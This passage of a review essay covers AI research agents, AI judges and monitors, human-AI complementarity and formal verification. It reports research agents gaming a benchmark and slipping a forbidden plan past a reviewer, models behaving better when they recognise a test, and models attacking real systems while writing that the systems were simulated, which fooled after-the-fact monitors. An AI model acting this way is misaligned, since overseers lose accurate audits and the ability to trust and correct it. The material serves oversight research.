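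The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Both papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, close to the authors' own first ideas, but dropped them after weak tests on small datasets. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results, so they failed because of poor judgement.

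Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI system had written the work. A run with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways, which is a partial check on the findings.

The contrast with Chen and colleagues' results arises largely because their agents had a score for comparing methods. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of producing a good method at each attempt. If it makes 150 attempts and a reliable score picks the best, it ends up with a good method more than 99.9% of the time. Without a score or any judgement of its own, it can only pick one at random, so its chance is still 5%. Chen and colleagues' results show that agents can generate and test many methods, but the selection relied on benchmarks that people had chosen.

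*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (October 2026) gives a more direct measurement. When the instructions stated every requirement, the models tested completed 49.0% of research tasks at the first attempt, compared with 89.1% of software tasks. When the instructions left some requirements out, the leading models kept 56–81% of their full score on the software tasks but only 30–66% on the research tasks. A missing software requirement usually makes some program fail, which the agent can see, whereas an experiment's code still runs without a proper control group.

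A numerical score is also unhelpful if it measures the wrong thing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) describes 13 research tasks used to study cheating by agents. In four of them, the automatic reward depends on changes to the task's working files rather than the research results, and in another it is always zero.

Kirgis and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle whether an AI reviewer could supply the missing score. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in some fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. AI systems might therefore be better at judging research than at doing it, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

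Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that there is no reliable way to score answers to the most important questions in alignment. Developers cannot release a dangerous system to see whether it causes a disaster, so people have to judge how much they can infer about it from an honesty test or an experiment on a weaker model, and they often judge wrongly. In most sciences later work corrects such mistakes, but in alignment the correction might come after a misaligned system is already in use. Training agents on human approval makes this worse, because the errors that survive are the ones reviewers don't notice. Several studies may also share a mistaken assumption, so they seem to support a conclusion independently when they don't.

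Bowkis and colleagues support their argument with few measurements, and they accept that human research has the same faults to some degree. Kirgis and colleagues' papers don't confirm the most serious of these concerns, since the experts spotted the papers' flaws at once. People can also turn some of these questions into scored ones. Chen and colleagues propose tools that would build a new benchmark from a few examples of a newly found failure. This would help with known failures, but the agents would still have no benchmark to optimise against for those nobody has noticed yet.

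### Where AI judges go wrong

Some biases of AI judges are easy to measure. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on only 65% of pairs of similar answers when it was shown each pair in both orders. Two weaker models judged answers padded with repetition to be better in about 91% of cases, compared with about 9% for GPT-4. Some judges also seemed to favour their own answers. These models are long out of date, but developers still have to check for the same biases. Order bias is the simplest to deal with, because a developer can run each comparison in both orders and discard verdicts that change.

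A judge that accepts a bad argument is harder to correct for, because running the comparison in a different order does not help. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the security incidents, those that could block actions as they happened reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this and concluded that no real harm had occurred.

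The monitor that looked for cheating in Chen and colleagues' study faced less resistance, because the agents were not trying hard to hide it. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents built training data that imitated the benchmarks, or described a forbidden plan so that it would get past the reviewer. None of these became a reported result. The monitor was the same model as the agents, so it might have missed cheating that they did not recognise as cheating.

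#### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, undermines audits, and more tests of the same kind cannot fix the problem. Suppose the invoice agent pays 10% of forged invoices in ordinary use but only 1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, an audit will measure a rate of 5.5%. If it recognises nine in ten, the measured rate will fall to 1.9%, even though the agent still pays 10% of forged invoices in ordinary use.

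Developers can check a model's writing for signs of evaluation awareness. Anthropic found such signs in some audit runs and chose its main case studies from runs without them, but cautioned that this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms. Treutlein and colleagues did not test saboteurs that could recognise an audit. When Chen and colleagues had agents work on larger models, they rejected any method that increased evaluation awareness. This removes the most obvious way to improve a score without improving behaviour, provided the awareness is detectable.

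In the security incidents, the models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of an exercise. Anthropic at first attributed the attacks to the models' belief that they were in an exercise, because they kept saying so. It later reran one model from points in the transcript with clearer evidence that the systems were real, and the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

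#### Reasoning that people can read

Written reasoning is nonetheless among the best evidence there is. The OpenAI and Apollo researchers learned from it that their models suspected a test, and Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating by its research agents because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, is less readable than that of earlier models. If reasoning continues to become less readable, people and AI monitors will have to rely more on what a system does, and developers will find it harder to tell whether a good result means that the model behaved well or that it recognised the test.

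## Combining human and AI judgement of the same output

If a human rater and an AI judge make different mistakes when assessing the same output, a combination of their judgements may be more accurate than either alone. Researchers call this complementarity. The combination has to be more accurate than the better judge, because otherwise the developer could use that judge alone without losing accuracy.

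A developer can combine human and AI judgement in two ways. With assistance, the AI gives the rater information before they judge, such as a list of possible answers or a set of quotations. With selection, the human and the AI judge separately and a rule picks one of their answers. Suppose the invoice agent proposes paying into a supplier's new bank account. An AI judge could show a clerk what looks suspicious about the email. Or the clerk and the AI could judge separately, and the company could follow the AI's verdict unless its confidence was below 70%, in which case it would follow the clerk's.

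Neither choosing between human and AI judgements by confidence nor giving human raters AI assistance works reliably yet. Choosing by confidence improved accuracy in fact-checking but did little across a wider range of safety tasks, and several kinds of assistance led raters to repeat the AI's mistakes.

### How much there is to gain

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used 3,957 items from eight datasets. The questions included whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and which of two replies a user had preferred. The 416 raters, recruited online, gave 35,613 judgements. Three people answered each item without help, and three others answered it with each of two kinds of help. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer. The AI in the main comparison was Claude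 Sonnet 4.6.

Let A be 1 if the AI answers an item correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let H be the same for the humans. Shi and colleagues define:

opportunity = P(H = 1 and A = 0)

risk = P(H = 0 and A = 1)

ceiling = P(A = 1) + opportunity

The opportunity is the share of items on which the human answer would correct an AI error. The risk is the share on which it would replace a correct AI answer with a wrong one. The ceiling is the accuracy of a perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever either side has one. For Sonnet and unassisted humans, the results were:

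| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| Humans wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

A perfect selector would reach the ceiling of 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. Starting from the humans gives the same figure, since 62.5 + 15.5 = 78.0. The selector's gain over the better source is always the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, here 12.7 points. If the risk were zero, the humans would already be right wherever the AI was, so the AI would add nothing.

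The gain also depends on how much human and AI errors overlap. The humans were right on only about 37% of the items the AI got wrong, because many questions that are hard for the AI are hard for people too. If the errors were independent, the humans would have been right on 62.5% of those items, which would raise the opportunity to 21.7% and the ceiling to 87.0%.

The errors of two AI models overlap even more than those of humans and a model. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between humans and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and a second model, Gemini 3 Flash. Unassisted humans corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although they were less accurate overall than either model. For example, when Sonnet and the humans disagreed about whether a robot should carry out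 an unsafe task with clearly specified objects and actions, the humans correctly refused 48 times and Sonnet twice.

These figures describe tasks the team chose partly because they were difficult for models. The team excluded any dataset on which a test model scored 70% or more, since a nearly perfect AI leaves little to correct. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found an opportunity of 8.9% with an AI that was stronger relative to its raters (68.9% against 49.9%).

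### Choosing between the two answers

A selector gains a point of accuracy for each point of opportunity it captures and loses one for each point of risk it incurs. In the table above, exactly one side is right on 28.2% of items. Always choosing the AI is right in 55% of those cases, and tossing a coin is right in half of them. The coin toss gives an overall accuracy of 63.9%, lower than using the AI alone. A selector that was right in 70% of those cases would reach 69.5% overall.

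Shi and colleagues tested 260 set-ups, which differed in the dataset, the confidence measure, its rescaling, and the AI and human answers they paired. In each, they tried rules such as taking the more confident answer, or using the human answer whenever the AI's confidence fell below a threshold. Even when they kept whichever rule did best on the test items, which biases the result upward, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. Some combinations helped. Across all test items pooled, choosing the side whose answers were more consistent beat either AI model alone by 0.9 points, but a perfect selector would have gained 12 or 13.

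The rules failed mainly because the confidence scores were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. This chance was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's, and 0.64 for agreement among the human raters. Developers can rescale confidence so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, but this doesn't help much if wrong answers still rank above right ones.

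Asking the model the same question several times has a similar weakness. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer five times out of five while all three humans gave the right one. Because both sides looked fully confident and the rule broke ties in favour of the AI, it discarded 39 correct human answers. Another rule, fitted to training data, chose Gemini on every item and so missed all 418 corrections that humans could have made.

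Selection did work in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind fact-checking study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025). Their AI searched the web to check 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers, 50 times each. Its confidence in a verdict was the share of valid results that agreed with the most common verdict. The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, and a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%.

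On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the order reversed, and the humans were more accurate than the AI (71.3% against 60.5%). Using the human answers for those sentences, which make up 14.6% of the total, raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues picked the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than it would be on new sentences. But a range of thresholds worked, and the same threshold worked again with a new set of human ratings.

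### Help that passes on the AI's mistakes

Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of AI assistance for raters. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but raters became much less likely to be right when the AI was wrong.

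| Help | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Change where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Raters are over-relying on the AI, since they do worse with help than without it on the items the AI gets wrong. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this. With Sonnet's help, the opportunity falls from 12.7% to about 7.1%, so even a perfect selector could reach only about 72.4% instead of 78.0%. If the developer trained a model on the assisted judgements, the training would reward more of the AI judge's mistakes.

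In one item, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. The reference answer was that the report was not deceptive, and all three unassisted raters agreed. The assisted raters saw one argument that the agent was trying to hide the real basis for the trade and another that it had partly disclosed that basis. All three called the report deceptive, but they were less confident than the unassisted raters.

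Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception dataset and 16% on the dataset of user preferences. Raters often had little to do on the smaller questions. Gemini filled in 96% of them on a dataset about cultural knowledge.

The comparison with unassisted raters is observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. On the robot tasks, the unassisted group had only 11 people, while the assisted groups had 21 and 43. The team also corrected two errors that had distorted the comparison. Some unassisted items had more than twice as many voters because of older data, and the team's software had discarded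 25.8% of unassisted answers to the cultural questions because of how people typed them.

"The AI was wrong" refers to the answer Sonnet or Gemini gave on its own, which was not always the advice raters saw. The answer and the advice probably differed most on questions that required looking up facts, where the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting raters. Sonnet's help cut accuracy on one set of such questions by 26.3 points. The lack of search cannot explain every drop in accuracy, because raters with either kind of help also became worse at spotting unsafe robot plans, which didn't involve search.

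Jain and colleagues' experiments make over-reliance a more likely explanation than a difference between groups of raters. The researchers split one pool of raters into ten groups and tested them at the same time. One group worked alone, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI fact-checker's output. When the AI was wrong about one of the 280 low-confidence sentences, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than unassisted raters, as did raters who saw only its verdict and confidence. A bonus for accurate answers did not remove the effect of showing the AI's reasoning and verdict.

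The most useful display showed the AI's search results and the passages it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. Average accuracy rose from 67.3% to 73.3%. When the AI was right, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the AI was wrong, it went from 61.5% to 64.0%, a difference too small to count as an improvement. Showing two opposing AI arguments, a simple form of debate, did not cause over-reliance or improve accuracy.

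For the low-confidence sentences, Jain and colleagues used the majority vote of raters who saw this evidence. Overall accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for unassisted raters. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with more experienced raters, the same approach reached 90.3% without evidence and 90.5% with it. In that round, raters' accuracy on the low-confidence sentences fell from 74.1% to 70.0% when they were shown the AI's full output and its confidence.

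### Why fact-checking went better

The two studies' findings on assistance conflict less than their headline results suggest. Both kinds of help that Shi and colleagues tested showed raters the AI's answers, and Jain and colleagues also found over-reliance when they showed raters a verdict with the AI's reasoning or confidence. Shi and colleagues did not test showing raters evidence without an answer, so their results don't show that it would fail on their tasks.

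Evidence may suit some tasks better than others, though. A rater who doubts a quotation can open the web page it came from. A rater judging whether an AI's message was deceptive has no such page to check, and when the assisting AI flags a passage as suspicious, it is already giving an opinion. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes three studies in which the best form of help also varied with the task, although the differences in one task were not statistically significant.

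Legal review is another task where people can check the AI against a source. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, ran a randomised trial in which 66 law students reviewed debt cases. One requirement, that the creditor must not request more than it did in the original complaint, closely resembles the invoice rule. An AI assistant gave a recommendation on each requirement and linked it to highlighted passages in the court files. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. This suggests that raters can benefit from seeing a verdict if they can check it quickly. However, this comparison is with unaided students, and complementarity would also require aided students to outperform the assistant alone.

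For selection, the most important difference is probably the quality of the confidence scores. The fact-checker's accuracy rose steadily with its confidence, and people outperformed it when its confidence was low. On the deception tasks that Xu and colleagues tested, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their best selection rule improved accuracy across all tasks by only 0.4 points, and their study was far too small to distinguish that gain from zero.

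Sending low-confidence items to people also helps only if people do better on those items. On cultural questions where Sonnet's five answers were divided, the humans were right and Sonnet wrong 33 times, and the reverse happened 17 times. On reasoning puzzles where its answers were divided, Sonnet was right and the humans wrong 17 times, and the reverse happened 11 times. Sending every uncertain item to a person would therefore improve accuracy on the cultural questions but reduce it on the puzzles.

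Shi and colleagues' own results suggest that the task matters too. On questions that required looking up facts, the best rule for choosing between Sonnet and individual unassisted raters scored 85.8%, compared with 81.2% for Sonnet alone. Gemini alone scored 89.2% on the same questions and gained only 0.1 points from the raters. Selection can therefore work on a fairly similar task outside Jain and colleagues' experiment, but it may help a more accurate model much less.

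For the forged invoice, this evidence favours showing the clerk the new email beside the supplier's earlier ones, without the AI judge's verdict. Shi and colleagues also suggest, but have not yet tested, asking raters for their own answer before they see any advice. Neither measure helps with an invoice that the AI judge confidently accepts, because the clerk sees only the low-confidence cases. In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, and its confidence was above the threshold on about 125 of them. Those 125 make up about three-quarters of the errors left in the 91.3% result.

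## What can be proved about a neural network and the system around it

A proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including cases where an AI judge is confidently wrong and no clerk checks its decision. Researchers can prove that a neural network's outputs stay within certain limits for every input in a given region. They can also prove that the system around the network never reaches a bad state, whatever the network does.

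Researchers can currently prove narrow properties of neural networks, mostly networks far smaller than a leading language model. They can also prove properties of the system around a network of any size, but those proofs need a correct model of what the network's actions do.

### Bounding a network's outputs

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. One of the most common is the ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Take a tiny network whose two inputs each lie between 0 and 1:

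y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − x₁

Suppose a developer wants to prove that y is never above 0. A person can do this by hand, but a program needs a method that also works on networks with thousands of ReLUs. The simplest is interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of each step's output from the ranges of the steps before it. Here x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1. The other term, −x₁, lies between −1 and 0. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ 1.

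That bound is valid but far too loose, since the true maximum is 0. The method ignores that both terms contain x₁. The ReLU can reach 1 only if x₁ is 1, and then −x₁ is −1.

One remedy is to divide the input range into slices and bound each slice separately. If the program splits x₁ into 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1, the upper bound in each half is 0.5. With n equal slices, the bound is 1/n, which approaches 0 but never reaches it. Slicing also takes much more computation when there are more inputs, because dividing each of five inputs into 100 slices makes 10 billion boxes to check.

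Linear relaxation keeps track of x₁ by replacing the ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above (z + 1)/2, the line that joins its two end points. Therefore

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 − x₁ = (1 − x₁ − x₂)/2 ≤ 1/2

This closes half the gap in a single pass. Zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) calls a well-established technique, track shared inputs in a similar way, by representing each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. They also give an upper bound of 0.5 in this example.

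Branching closes the rest of the gap by splitting the problem into two cases, one for each side of the ReLU. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the ReLU outputs x₁ − x₂, and y = −x₂. If x₁ < x₂, the ReLU outputs 0, and y = −x₁. In both cases y cannot exceed 0, which proves the property.

The strongest tools combine linear bounds with case splitting, an approach called branch and bound. They compute linear bounds first, and if these don't settle the question, they split a ReLU into its two cases and compute bounds again for each. A network with 300 ReLUs could have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the method is practical only if the bounds settle most of them early.

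### What current tools can handle

An annual competition measures progress in neural network verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, whose main track had 13 tools and 3,373 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a region of inputs, a property and a time limit, often of about two minutes or less. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 of them and finding an input that violates it in the other 1,182.

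A deliberately simple entry that used linear bounds without branching proved only 544 properties. It also ran without a graphics processor, so the lack of branching may not fully explain the low count.

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the same class |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice on turning obeys set rules over ranges of aircraft states |
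| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | The estimate stays in range, or moves the right way, as sensor readings change |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | The label stays the same if one or more of 150,528 pixel values change |

The image classifier in the last row was also the largest network in the previous year's competition, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Most of the properties concern small changes to one particular input.

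The 94% also depends on which problems people submitted. Ladner and colleagues include figures for image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, one network labelled 83.5% of test images correctly. The verifier could prove for only 66.0% of the test images that the label would stay correct if each pixel changed by up to 2/255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the two figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six networks and 60,000 problems, about 5% remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

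The sentence filter is the closest of these examples to a language model, but its proof leaves out much of the system. One version recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns the sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that takes those numbers as input. If someone phrases the question in a new way and its numbers fall outside the region the proof covers, the filter is not guaranteed to recognise it.

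The verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems and had no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

A clean record is weaker evidence than it appears, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They discover a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. It would be safer if each tool output a proof that a small, separate program could check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal.

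### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try every one. A verifier therefore has to use the model's internals.

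In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes proofs about it shorter. They used small transformers trained to output the largest of a few numbers. For sequences of four numbers from 0 to 63, a brute-force proof must run the network on about 16.8 million inputs. Someone who knows that the network works by attending to the largest number can reason about many sequences at once.

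The team compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Each strategy gave a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was the many small differences between the explanation and the actual weights. These differences follow no pattern, so the proof must use the worst case for each one, and the worst cases add up.

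More recent work covers language models, but only single layers of them. Researchers often interpret a layer by training a second network to reproduce the layer's values using features that people can label. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) give an example in which an auditor reads these features to decide whether to block a request. The features first suggest that the request is about growing a pathogen. After a slight rewording that keeps the meaning, they suggest it is about workplace culture, and the auditor would let it through.

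Ladner and Althoff then proved limits on how far the stand-ins can differ from the layers of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Each proof covers a region that includes a sentence and versions of it with synonyms. The limits were larger for later layers, arguably too large for meaningful interpretation. Deliberate attacks also found larger differences in those layers, so looseness in the proved limits is not the only reason for the increase.

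Retraining one stand-in to be easier to verify cut the proven limit by about 90%, but the proof could still guarantee only that two or three of the 20 most active features would stay in the top 20 when the wording changed. This is partly due to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction for 21% of paraphrases that replaced a single word.

These guarantees do not extend to the whole model. Verifiers cannot yet track a region of inputs through all of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff built a separate region for each layer from the values that altered inputs produced there. The certified results in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) are also limited, covering only attention in the first two layers of GPT-2 for neighbourhoods of five sample inputs.

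### A shield, step by step

The payment gate for the invoice agent avoids these difficulties, because its proof does not depend on how the agent works. The gate can check each payment separately, since refusing one has no later consequences. Physical systems are harder, because an action that is harmless now can make a later accident unavoidable.

Suppose a neural network controls the pump that fills a tank with a capacity of 10 units. The pump runs at 0, 1, 2 or 3 units a minute. Each minute the network can raise or lower the rate by one or keep it the same, and the tank then receives water at the new rate. People may draw water off, but a proof cannot assume that they will. These rules form a world model, a mathematical description of the environment in which a system acts.

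At level 9 and rate 3, the tank has not yet overflowed, but nothing can prevent an overflow, because the level reaches 11 even if the pump slows to 2. A program can find all such states by repeated deletion. It starts with the 44 combinations of level and rate and deletes those from which every choice causes an overflow within a minute. These are level 10 at rate 2, and levels 9 and 10 at rate 3. It then deletes any state from which every choice leads to an overflow or a deleted state. This removes level 8 at rate 3, because slowing down leads to level 10 at rate 2. The next pass deletes nothing, so the remaining 40 states are safe.

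A shield is a program that passes on the network's command only if the next state is safe, and otherwise substitutes a safe command. Here it slows the pump by one. If nobody draws water, a run might go like this:

| Minute | Level and rate before | Rate requested | Result if allowed | What the shield does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, rate 2 | 3 | Level 7, rate 3: safe | Allows it |
| 2 | 7, rate 3 | 3 | Level 10, rate 3: unsafe | Sets rate 2, level becomes 9 |
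| 3 | 9, rate 2 | 2 | Level 11: overflow | Sets rate 1, level becomes 10 |
| 4 | 10, rate 1 | 0 | Level 10, rate 0: safe | Allows it |

The command in minute 2 would leave the tank exactly full, so a check that only looked for an overflow in the next minute would allow it. The pump would then add at least 2 more units in minute 3.

### Certificates

In this example the safe states also have a formula. Write h for the level and r for the pump's rate, and let

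B(h, r) = h + r(r − 1)/2 − 10

The middle term is the water the pump still adds while it slows to a stop. A state is safe exactly when B ≤ 0. B is a barrier function, a kind of certificate, which means that it may be hard to find but is easy to check. The check has three parts:

- B is at most 0 at the start. For an empty tank with the pump off, it is −10.
- B is above 0 whenever the tank overflows, because h is then above 10 and the middle term is never negative.
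- If B is at most 0, some command keeps it there. Slowing the pump adds r − 1 to the level and takes r − 1 off the middle term, so B does not rise. If the pump is already off, leaving it off has the same effect.

By the same induction as for the payment gate, the shielded tank never overflows, however long it runs and whatever the network requests.

For more complicated systems, researchers train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. They then need a network verifier to check that the certificate's conditions hold in every state. The 2026 competition drew one set of problems from nine control tasks of this kind, with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Another set concerned the stability of a controller for a small drone. A small network trained to approximate the real equations represented the drone's physics, so the proof applies to the approximation.

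When the environment is random, absolute safety may be impossible, but a supermartingale can still bound the risk. This is a quantity V that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the starting value of V. If the chance were higher, V would have to rise on average.

Suppose the level h of a tank rises by one with probability 1/3 and falls by one with probability 2/3 each minute. Level 10 is unsafe, and the run ends if the tank empties. Let V = 2^(h−10). A step up doubles V and a step down halves it, so its average after a step is (1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2)V = V. Since V is never negative and equals 1 at level 10, the chance of reaching level 10 from level 4 is at most V's starting value, 1/64, or about 1.6%. The exact figure is about 1.5%.

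Such bounds can also be too weak to use. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies a supermartingale argument to a measure of lost human control that ranges from 0 to 1. Over 100 rounds, the resulting formula guarantees only that the measure has at most a 99.6% chance of exceeding 0.9.

Shields and certificates depend on the world model. If the real pump fails to slow down in minute 2, the tank will be full with the pump still at rate 3, and will overflow. Delgrange (2026) notes in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that these methods either assume an accurate model or fully known dynamics, or do not scale to large domains. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot knows the main corridor well and finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never met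 the forklifts there. A shield built on that model would let the robot take the shortcut.

For the invoice agent, how a payment changes an order's total is easy to model, but nobody has a comparable model of how an email affects a supplier. Even if someone built one, whether it could be trusted would be a separate problem.

### Properties without a formal definition

Every property so far is a statement about numbers, such as a tank's level or an image's label. There is no accepted way to state "the agent is honest" as a condition on a network's inputs and outputs, so a verifier cannot prove it.

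Nayebi defines truthfulness formally, but only for a finite artificial language. Each sentence in the language comes with a list of the situations in which it is true, and an agent is truthful if everything it says is true in the actual situation. This works for "the pump is on" but not for "this supplier seems reliable", because English has no list of the situations in which that sentence is true.

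Truth is also different from honesty. Under this definition, an honest mistake counts as a lie, and an agent counts as truthful if it says "I have paid every invoice you approved" without mentioning that it also paid one nobody approved.

For real language models, Nayebi suggests using a score for factual accuracy and learned scores for other goals, such as deferring to people. His theorem bounds the chance of failure if the learned scores, taken together, are close to the true ones in every possible history. That condition is very strong, and testing on examples cannot establish it.

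### Whether an agent will ever misbehave

No program can correctly decide for every possible agent whether it will ever misbehave, even if misbehaviour is precisely defined. Nayebi proves this using the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will eventually stop.

Suppose a verifier could always determine correctly whether an agent will ever misbehave. For any program P, we could build an agent that only runs P and, if P stops, makes a forbidden payment. This agent misbehaves if and only if P stops, so the verifier could determine whether any given program stops.

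Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no test can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a test existed, someone could write a program that applies the test to itself and then does the opposite of what the test predicts, so the test would be wrong about that program.

The result means that no single method can work for all agents, but many particular agents are easy to prove safe, such as one that can only print the time. The result also assumes unlimited memory. A closed machine with finite memory must eventually repeat a state, so in principle someone could run it until it does. This doesn't help in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

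Nayebi lists three responses: restrict the kinds of agent allowed, accept probabilistic guarantees, or rely on layers of incentives, detection and response. He considers the first unlikely in practice and looks instead at a limited time horizon.

If an agent and its environment are simulated programs with no randomness, a verifier can always find out whether the agent will misbehave within its next 1,000 steps by running it for 1,000 steps. But if ten different things can happen at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible runs, and the verifier can only sample them.

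Sampling provides statistical evidence about risk but cannot show that the risk is zero. If 3,000 sampled runs contain no misbehaviour, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. Nayebi defines an agent as safe if its chance of misbehaving within the horizon is exactly zero. However, the test in his proof accepts any agent whose estimated rate is below one in four, so an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would normally pass.

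A check over a limited horizon also doesn't cover what happens afterwards. An invoice agent that starts stealing at its 1,001st payment would pass a perfect check of the first 1,000. The payment gate would still limit that agent to each order's total. The undecidability result doesn't rule this out, because the gate's proof is about one short program, not the agent.

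## Turning what people want into rules a machine can check

The payment gate and the water-tank shield each enforce a rule that somebody had already written. Writing such a rule means translating what a person wants into logic or code. Many rules also need a second translation, from what an agent did into the facts the rule depends on. A program can read the size of a payment from the bank's records, but someone has to judge whether an email to a customer counts as a warning. Language models now do much of both kinds of translation.

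Nobody can prove that either translation is correct, because a wish and an email are not formal objects. But tests catch many bad rules. In recent studies, at best about a third of the rules that language models wrote could be shown to be right, although the tests account for part of that shortfall. A wrong fact is harder to catch, because the program that applies the rule accepts whatever facts it receives.

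### Rules that an agent can obey uselessly

The invoice agent must never pay a supplier more than was ordered. A language model could easily translate that as:

Draft 1: no payment is larger than the total of its order.

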